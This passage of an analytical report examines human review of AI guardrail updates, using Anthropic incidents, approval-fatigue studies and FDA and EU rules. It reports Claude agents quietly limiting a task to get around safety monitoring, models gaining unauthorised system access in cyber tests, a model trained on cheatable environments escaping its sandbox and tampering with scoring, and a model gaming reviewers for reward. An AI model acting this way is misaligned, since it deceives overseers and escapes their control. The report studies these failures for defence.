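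*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to release Fable quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard by rephrasing a blocked request until a version gets through, so the company has to block a wider range of requests to catch the variations. Doing this without blocking too many harmless requests takes time. If the safeguard is invisible, an attacker can't easily tell which attempts have worked, so a narrow rule that produces few false blocks may be enough.

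This reasoning is plausible, but secrecy also makes false blocks harder to find. Users can complain about a refusal they see, but if they get a deliberately weak answer, they may blame the model's ability or abandon a good idea because the answer made it look bad. Anthropic's claim of very few false blocks therefore depended on its own measurements, which the people affected had almost no chance to correct. Users whose requests the safeguard never touched also had reason to doubt their answers.

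Anthropic had otherwise taken care with the safeguard. Early prototypes made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning and show apparent distress. Anthropic tracked these problems and says it fixed them before release. It also interviewed its models about the plan. Most safety rules get much less scrutiny, but the people who approved the safeguard still misjudged what customers would accept.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept the restriction after the reversal and continued to defend it, citing national security and its ban on using Claude to build competing models. Flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8, or developers receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false blocks while it improved the classifiers.

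Fable's biology safeguard, which was visible from the start, gives some idea of the problems a quick launch can cause for users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that an update had reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own testing. Until then, questions about lab results or symptoms could trigger the switch. This had affected users for about six weeks, not counting June 12 to July 1, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). To release safeguards that were both visible and precise, Anthropic would have had to launch later or leave more gaps.

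### Quality regressions in Claude

Anthropic has also published post-mortems about changes that were not supposed to affect the quality of Claude's answers. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the answers had become worse or less consistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this looked like normal variation at first, but Anthropic eventually found three faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and the third made the system choose poorer output too often.

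Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a sharp rise in misdirected requests to August 29, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Anthropic already ran benchmarks and released changes to small canary groups first, but neither precaution had revealed the faults. Fixes and rollbacks began on September 2 and reached every service by September 18, according to FAUN.dev. Many companies would approve such a traffic change in advance as a standard change, because they would not expect it to alter what a model writes.

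A second set of problems affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that went wrong in different ways.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On March 4, it reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long delays sometimes made the tool look frozen. In its tests, medium reasoning had produced slightly worse answers but much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change, and they soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. The company first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, so it restored the old default on April 7.

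The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. The program was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting it at every later step, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and a staff trial. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most staff sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

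The third change was an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no regressions and released it on April 16. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

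This last case most closely resembles a machine-written policy update. A reviewer could read and understand the new instruction in seconds and see no reason to object. Its effect on the quality of Claude's code showed up only in a test that nobody had thought to run earlier, and that effect depended partly on other changes to the same prompt. OpenAI's update had also combined changes that looked fine separately, so a supplier that approves rules one at a time should also test the complete set.

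Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic over a different period, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Frequent guardrail updates would make the cause of such a decline harder to find. At Sangfor's rate of 14 updates in two months, the AI company would have released about three more updates during the 15 days that an error like the reasoning bug stayed live, and engineers would have had to work out which update to undo.

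InfoQ (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different versions of the program from its customers. A customer-side audit by Stella Laurenzo did better, finding in 6,852 session files that Claude had begun to edit code before researching the problem. Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the public version, test every change to the prompt more widely and gradually release changes that might affect quality.

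Anthropic also had two of its models review the code that caused the reasoning bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is a very small sample, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the models would raise false alarms, but this kind of review takes little time and could come before human review.

### Who noticed first and how long the changes lasted

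| Change | Approval | Who noticed first | Time until reversal or fix | Did the reversal work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | OpenAI approved it despite doubts | Some testers before release, then users and staff | About 5 days | Yes |
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Someone bypassed review | Users | About a day | Yes |
| Claude server faults | They got past tests and canaries | Users | About a month | Yes, in stages |
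| Goblins | No decision mentioned | Users and a safety researcher | About 4 months | Partly, as GPT-5.5 had the habit too |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | Anthropic approved and announced it | Users | 34 days | Yes |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | It passed human and automatic reviews | Users | 15 days | Yes |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | Anthropic approved it after weeks of tests | Wider tests, after users complained | 4 days | Yes |
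| Fable 5 hidden safeguard | Anthropic approved and disclosed it | Outside readers of the system card | About 2 days | Yes, with a warning of more false blocks |

Tests before release did not give a clear warning in any of these cases, though incident reports would not include changes that testing stopped. In most cases, users reported the problem. Rollback usually worked, and the companies spent more time detecting and diagnosing the problem than undoing it. A rollback button would not have shortened the 15-day reasoning bug by much.

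The reduction in reasoning lasted the longest of the three Claude Code changes, even though users complained soon after its release and Anthropic knew what it had changed. The company's staff had chosen this trade-off and looked for ways to keep it. Human approval may therefore make some changes slower to reverse, because someone has already accepted their disadvantages.

Relying on users also reduces their trust. Fortune (2026) reports that some Claude Code customers cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

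### Failures that users could not report

Anthropic's most serious guardrail failure lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and users did not reveal it. During that time, the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

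The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the system did not record the requests it should have stopped. Shadow mode also turns off enforcement, but it keeps logging. If Anthropic had separated the two functions, its staff could have seen a growing list of suspicious requests.

Without that list, Anthropic had to search the stored conversations afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 of them as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest from people testing the model's defences. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but people read only a small sample of the other conversations, so they would probably have missed anything Sonnet 5 overlooked.

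In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic assessed the risk from its models as very low. It has since corrected that assessment to low and now thinks similar unknown failures are more likely than it had believed.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's account, recommends regularly sending known harmful requests through a filter to check that it still responds. One such request a day could have exposed the gap within 24 hours, without anyone reviewing individual rules. The commentary also describes a filter on Claude's training data that failed across several model generations, partly because teams had conflicting ideas about who was responsible for it.

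The same commentary describes an experiment in which AI agents, rather than people, decided to limit the work. Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitoring systems but would make a model misbehave. One agent wrote in a shared notebook that the task amounted to getting around safety monitoring, and that it would refine existing methods instead of looking for new ones. Other agents read the note and did the same. The automatic scores continued to look normal, and only after three days did a person who thought progress was slow open the notebook.

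The incident breached no safety defences, but a system that writes safety rules could fail in the same way. If the model avoided writing some kinds of rule, an acceptance gate would still pass the good rules it submitted, and a person approving them one by one would have no reason to refuse any. People would notice the missing rules only if they read the model's working notes or compared its output with the list of failures it was supposed to fix.

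## Studies of human approval: what reviewers catch and what they cost

Incident reports leave out the bad changes that reviewers stopped, so they can't be used to measure how often sign-off works. Better evidence comes from comparing teams that approve changes in different ways, or from planting a fault and counting how many reviewers notice it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which 86% of reviewers approved a clearly dangerous command. Other findings are more encouraging, and the differences between them suggest when sign-off is worthwhile.

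### Approval boards and failed changes

DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who build and run software about how their organisations release changes (*Accelerate*, 2019). It sorted respondents into four groups by four measures: how often they release, how long finished code takes to reach users, how long service takes to recover after a failure, and what share of changes cause a problem that needs repair. The best group, 20% of the sample, typically released several times a day, and 0–15% of its changes failed. The worst group, 12% of the sample, released between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of its changes failed.

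DORA found that people whose organisations required a change advisory board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the worst-performing group. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, which is the main argument for having it. But people who knew what it took to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the best-performing group.

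DORA's explanation is that extra approvals slow releases, so changes pile up and go out in larger, riskier batches, and its data fit this explanation. A guardrail supplier with a weekly approval committee would have the same problem, since five rules that take effect together are harder to test than five introduced separately.

Most organisations with approval boards were not in the worst group, despite the figure of 2.6. DORA doesn't give the share of respondents who had formal approval, but if it was half, about 17% of them were in the worst group, compared with 7% of the others. Two of the four measures also concern speed, so a board that delays releases lowers an organisation's ranking even if it never lets a bad change through. The lack of a link between formal approval and failed changes is more informative, though not finding a benefit in a survey doesn't show that there is none.

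The survey also can't establish that approval boards cause poor performance. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, in which case the failures came first. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse, and they tend to have both heavier procedures and more entangled software. All the answers were self-reported and collected at a single time. DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably over-represents people who already liked its preferred methods. The link between approval and performance was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while most of the other links DORA reports met a much stricter threshold. The survey also dates from 2019, when people still wrote nearly all of the changes.

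DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team approve every change while the work is still in progress, with automatic limits as a backstop. This satisfies segregation of duties, which DORA's *Streamlining change approval* describes as a common regulatory requirement that somebody other than the author approve a change. The author is less obvious when a model writes a safety rule. It makes sense to treat the person who runs the rule-writing system as the author and have somebody else approve the rule, as Uber does with its independent reviewers.

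DORA would limit the board to improving the process and deciding trade-offs between business goals and risk. Whether a bank's assistant should discuss gambling at all is one such trade-off, and it doesn't come up in every update.

### How often people approve what an agent asks

Claude Code traditionally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them.

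A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless. If 97% of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out what reviewers miss, researchers have to show them requests they should refuse.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no actual harm. Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode, in which a language model decides whether an action may go ahead. Its published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

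| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89.0%. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have caught 89.6%, so adding a person to the automatic check would have made almost no difference. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that auto mode missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, contrary to the common argument that human reviewers notice what machines overlook.

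Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to safety rules. The testers worked in an artificial environment. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful than usual, but they had no files of their own to lose and no reason to care about the outcome. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. It also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default.

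Records of real use show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who prefer manual approval may do riskier work, which could explain part of the difference.

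Many users also avoid approval requests altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An approval step that interrupts people too often may therefore protect nobody. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were starting to bypass approvals.

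Interruptions for approval also slow programmers down. Users at business customers that adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more finished code changes. The gain from dropping approval requests may be smaller, since the keenest programmers were probably the first to switch.

The earlier calculation about the gambling rule assumed that a reviewer would catch half of the defects, which made review worth a delay of up to 14 hours. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, the limit falls to about four hours. If the reviewer catches 5%, as the late-session testers did, it falls to less than an hour and a half, and the supplier would do better to spend the time on tests.

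### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, but only 3% of individual requests. The 39% isn't a detection rate, because users can reject a safe plan for being too complicated or for solving the wrong problem. But it shows that the same kind of user will read a proposal and refuse it when they are asked once, before the work starts, about something they have an opinion on.

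Approving a safety rule could resemble either task. Sangfor released 14 updates in two months, about one every four days, which leaves plenty of time to review each one like a plan. CrowdStrike's 10 to 12 detection rules a day would give a single reviewer more than 50 in a working week. The comparison with the testers is rough because they saw their 50 requests in one session. Still, a reviewer with that many rules would have little time to think about any of them, and would have little reason to expect a serious fault after months without one.

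### Correct warnings that reviewers dismissed

Clicking through an agent's requests resembles what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the training of Anthropic's models.

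The account followed three incidents, disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also suspended higher-risk training environments, which are practice tasks that models learn from by trial and error. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that some of these environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Before restarting its own tests, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

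A flawed training environment can reward a model for cheating, so Anthropic used an automated system to look for flaws and pass suspicious cases to human reviewers. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and the reviewers couldn't keep up with the flagged cases. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs and a new certification.

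Anthropic admits that in some cases human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't say how many cases there were, or how many of the other flags were false alarms. The second number would help in judging the reviewers, because someone who has investigated nine false alarms has reason to doubt the tenth. Anthropic is making flags harder to dismiss and also trying to make them more accurate. Improving accuracy seems at least as important, because strict criteria for dismissing inaccurate flags would mostly create delay.

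Such flaws could do a lot of damage. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models didn't go nearly as far in the cybersecurity simulations. The company suspects that flawed environments contributed to the July incidents, but it hasn't traced the incidents to particular flags that reviewers dismissed.

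A guardrail reviewer could make the same mistake with a machine-written rule that fails its acceptance gate, for instance by deciding that the test cases were unrealistic, though sometimes they will be. A supplier could let one person refuse a rule that passed its tests, but require a second person and a written reason to release one that failed.

### When the author writes for the reviewer

Models can also learn what reviewers like. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on one of its models, Mythos Preview, partly because the model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. If a supplier trained its rule-writing model on which rules people approved, the model might similarly learn to write rules that look careful to reviewers.

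Anthropic designed auto mode with this risk in mind. The model that approves actions sees the user's messages and the commands Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations, because those could persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the model got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

People may react differently, and a human reviewer usually needs some explanation of a rule. But a supplier could show the reviewer which decisions the rule changes before showing the model's argument for it, so that the reviewer can form an opinion before reading the argument.

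### Readable rules and the people who trust them

Readability is one of the main arguments for the logical conditions that AutoSpec writes. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners, all with more than a year's experience of machine-learning systems, to compare its rules with the decisions of a language model used as a classifier. The practitioners went through four scenarios, two with code and two with household robots. For each one, they saw what the agent had done, the correct label and each method's explanation of its decision. Their average ratings, out of 5, were:

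| | AutoSpec's rules | Language model as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding the decision | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Ease of improving the method | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust in using it in production | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Ten practitioners answered three questions about each of four scenarios, which gave 120 comparisons. They preferred AutoSpec to the classifier in 101 and rated the two equally in the other 19. They could suggest exact changes to a rule but doubted that rewording the classifier's instructions would have a predictable effect. Being able to suggest exact changes is an advantage for someone who has to amend a draft rule rather than just accept or reject it.

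However, the study measured ratings, not whether anyone caught a bad rule. The practitioners already had the correct label, so they never had to discover that a decision was wrong. The version of AutoSpec without logic programming produced rules in the same readable form, and a reader might have rated them highly too, even though on code they missed 26 of 38 unsafe traces. Trust of 4.80 out of 5 is useful if the rules deserve it, but it could also make reviewers less likely to look for faults.

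Anthropic's method would work well here. Researchers could give some reviewers a sound rule and others the same rule with a planted fault, such as an exception that lets attackers through, then count how many reject each version. If readability raises the catch rate from, say, 14% to 30%, the researchers would need about 100 reviewers in each group for an 80% chance of a clear result.

### Whether a model could be the reviewer

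If people miss so much, a supplier might use a model to approve rules instead. Auto mode easily beat the testers at spotting clearly dangerous commands. It did somewhat worse in Anthropic's earlier trial, where it missed nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the code's history.

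These mistakes concern authority, which sign-off is also supposed to settle. The person who made the request knows what they meant and could say so in seconds. Anthropic itself says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

After the safety company Apollo Research showed where auto mode's check failed, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it with new attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks it would previously have missed, but it also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Because updates can introduce new failures like these, a model that approves rules would itself need change control.

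A dangerous command is also fairly easy to judge, but whether a proposed rule is a good idea may be a matter of opinion that no test can settle. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this sort of judgment by having models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and comparing their choices with those of experts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs. The estimate for another human expert was 77%. Almost all the other models were close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

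With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, as they appear to be, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. That result is more worrying than the uncertain ranking, because someone choosing between two draft rules for the same gap in a guardrail faces the same kind of comparison. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question.

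A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable used very little computation, so neither had a fair chance. The objection is reasonable, and both might do better with more time. But ten minutes is probably more than reviewers get in many approval queues.

Before discussing the proposals, the human experts agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Agreement rose to 68% when they talked in pairs and kept only the judgments they felt strongly about, and dropping the close calls raised it to 77%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. A supplier that relies on one reviewer for a difficult rule may therefore get an answer that depends on which reviewer it uses. A short conversation with a second reviewer would at least catch the misreadings.

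Experts agree much more about concrete behaviour. In *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety separately scored 50 records of how AI systems had defended against misuse, and their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This measure isn't directly comparable with the one in *TASTE*, but the difference is consistent with reviewers judging examples more reliably than proposals.

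A model scored the same records far too generously. Its average was 82.5 points, nearly 24 above the experts', and the gap was largest in the cases that the experts considered most unsafe. It ranked the records in roughly the same order as the experts did, so such a model could help to choose which cases a person should read first. But a supplier that required a score of 80 from the model would be setting a much lower standard than it intended.

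A second model's agreement with the first provides limited assurance. In an astronomy pilot, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared labels from people and models. Two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items. After allowing for chance, their agreement was about three times as high as the agreement between people, yet neither model agreed well with the professional human readers. The models probably shared some assumptions. The overlap in assumptions is likely to be greater when the same model both writes and audits guardrail code, as in EVOLVE.

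Models do much better when they can find out whether they were right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computation and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The margin is uncertain, but the model is ahead even at the low end of the range.

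A supplier could divide the work between models and human reviewers based on whether a task provides feedback. A model can search for requests that a new gambling rule wrongly blocks, since each attempt gives it a result to learn from. Deciding whether the charity for people with gambling addictions should have different rules from the bank gives no such result. *IDEAlign* (2026) compared model judges with education experts and recommends using the models to sort cases for human review, but not to replace it. That role seems about right for tasks like this.

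### Forms of review that have support

The evidence indirectly favours small, readable changes over large ones. DORA found that slow approval was associated with bigger and riskier releases, and AutoSpec's practitioners could suggest precise edits to individual conditions. For a retrained classifier, a reviewer needs a sample of the decisions that changed, which would also be useful for a readable rule. The *FUSE* specialists agreed strongly with one another, which is a reason to expect this to work, but they were scoring records of behaviour, not approving updates.

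Reviewers also need few enough decisions to think about each one. Auto mode limits them by asking the user only when it can't make progress, for example after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A guardrail supplier could let an automatic check handle routine updates and send people the ones that add exceptions, affect a new group of customers or change an unusual number of decisions. The check will sometimes sort updates wrongly, so people should also see a few, chosen at random, that it treated as routine.

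Reviewers most need the power to block a release when the measurements look good. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. Letting a single reviewer block a release, at least until someone more senior had answered the objection in writing, would have given the testers' concern some weight. It would also have delayed good updates whenever a tester was mistaken.

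A supplier can test its own reviewers by occasionally adding a faulty rule to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents the rule from taking effect, and recording whether the reviewer refuses it. If a reviewer catches all of ten such rules, the supplier can be 95% confident that the reviewer's true catch rate is at least 74%. If the reviewer catches none, the rate is at most 26%, with the same confidence. The supplier should also count refusals of sound rules, because a reviewer who rejects everything would also catch every faulty rule.

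Proper review is practical only if updates are infrequent enough. If two people spend an hour each on every update, Sangfor's 14 updates would take 28 hours of work over two months. At CrowdStrike's pace, the same review would take about 22 hours a day. This would occupy roughly three full-time employees, who would need regular breaks from reviewing to stay alert.

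## What laws, standards and company policies require

The law does little to stop a supplier from releasing machine-written safety rules without human sign-off. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York require companies to manage and document risk, but none requires a named person to approve each change to a chatbot's guardrail. Security standards come closer to requiring this, and the most detailed scheme for approving changes in advance comes from medicine.

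### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem early because makers of AI medical devices also want to keep retraining their products. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

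FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts that a plan should contain. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary page for the 2025 version lists the same three parts.

In the first part, the manufacturer describes each planned change and the reason for it, how often updates will come, and whether they will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals or patients. It also has to state whether a person or the software will implement each change. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These could include retraining a model on new data from the same kind of patients, but not changing the device's intended use.

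The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It covers four things:

- how the manufacturer will collect data and keep the test data away from the people who develop the model
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what triggers retraining
- the tests, with pass marks fixed in advance
- how updates will reach users, what users will learn about them, and how the manufacturer will monitor the results.

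The tests should compare each new version with both the last version and the original device, to protect against the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. If a change misses its pass mark, the manufacturer has to resolve the failure or else record it and abandon the change. The guidance also includes a long list of questions for manufacturers. Many of them suit guardrails well, such as how to stop developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse, and whether there are criteria for a rollback.

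The third part is the impact assessment. It compares the device with each change alone to the unchanged device, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests keep the risks under control. It also covers how the changes affect each other and their combined effect. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, which combined several changes that each looked beneficial, is a good reason to assess both.

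The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new authorisation. Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 version, confirms that changes outside the plan require a new submission.

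Under the plan, the regulator no longer decides on each update separately, but the company must still approve any update that a person implements. The FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve changes to a device's design and to record the approvals. Since February 2026, those rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard whose requirements the FDA considers substantially similar to its earlier ones.

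The FDA's position is less clear on updates that software makes by itself. The agency is willing to consider them, but it suggests strict limits on their range and advises manufacturers to discuss them with it first. It doesn't explain how a company can review and approve a change that nobody sees before it takes effect. Presumably the company would approve the software and its limits, so the approval would cover a procedure rather than a particular change.

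The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (August 2026) also allows both automatic and manual changes. Under its principles, manufacturers should keep monitoring the accumulated changes and confirm that the evidence still supports the device's intended use. Some countries do not yet accept predetermined change control plans.

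### A change plan for the bank's guardrail

Here is how a plan might look for the invented guardrail that misses gambling requests. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The supplier may retrain the guardrail up to once a week to recognise new wording or disguises for requests that the gambling policy already forbids. It may not add a forbidden subject or remove an existing protection. |
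| Modification protocol | Each version has to pass tests on fresh requests that the rule-writing model has never seen. One test has 300 requests from people who want help to stop gambling, and the guardrail may wrongly block at most five. The version then runs in shadow mode for a day, followed by a canary release with automatic rollback. |
| Impact assessment | The main risk is to people who ask about gambling for good reasons. After every ten updates, the supplier compares the current version with the original on recent traffic, and a person reads a sample of the differences. |

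The limit of five wrong blocks is strict enough to be useful without stopping sound updates. A version that wrongly blocks 0.5% of these requests would pass more than 99% of the time, while one that wrongly blocks 5% would pass less than 1% of the time.

Suppose the model now proposes four updates. The first teaches the guardrail some new betting slang and passes every test, so the supplier can release it under the plan. The second works equally well on slang but wrongly blocks nine of the 300 people who want help, which is over the limit of five, so the supplier records the failure and keeps the old version. The third would also stop the assistant from discussing debt, because many of the gambling conversations mention it. It might pass every test, but the plan doesn't cover new subjects, so a person has to decide. The fourth would raise the limit on wrong blocks to ten so that more updates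 pass. This changes the plan itself, so whoever authorised the plan would have to authorise the new version.

The third update is the kind that leads to policy drift, and the plan stops it even if nobody notices a pattern across 200 releases. I think this is the best feature of the FDA's scheme, because it depends on a written boundary rather than a score.

A device plan is an imperfect fit for a guardrail. The FDA expects manufacturers to know in advance what they will change, which is harder for a guardrail because people reword their requests to get past it. The plan above would cover a new way of disguising gambling requests, but not a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. Chatbots also have no regulator equivalent to the FDA, so the supplier would need somebody else with the power to refuse a plan, such as the bank, through its contract, or a committee that doesn't answer to the team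 that runs the rule-writing model.

### The EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

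For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A company can therefore write and approve its own change plan, whereas the FDA would review a medical device manufacturer's plan.

Most chatbot guardrails fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A bank's assistant that answers general questions is not high-risk, but a system that decides who gets a loan is, and the rules would also cover a guardrail built into it. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

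Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems while they are in use. A person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Someone could have all of these powers without seeing a new safety rule before it takes effect. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have required similar approval for changes to rules, but they did not.

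Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have procedures for managing modifications and a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. A bank that let a model rewrite the guardrail of a supplier's loan system could therefore take on the supplier's legal duties, perhaps without realising it.

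Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the EU AI Act, which have applied since August 2, 2025 and which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, each signatory writes a safety framework and reviews it at least once a year. Measure 1.3 requires every update to have a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

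The code also requires a report on each model's risks. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update this report if something materially undermines the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, for example if a safeguard turns out to be much weaker than it believed. Routinely retraining a classifier would rarely reach that threshold. Many small updates might reach it together, and the developer would have to notice this itself. However, the code does require a new report on the developer's most capable models at least every six months. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for managing these risks at every level of the organisation, but it doesn't specify who approves a new filter.

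### California and New York

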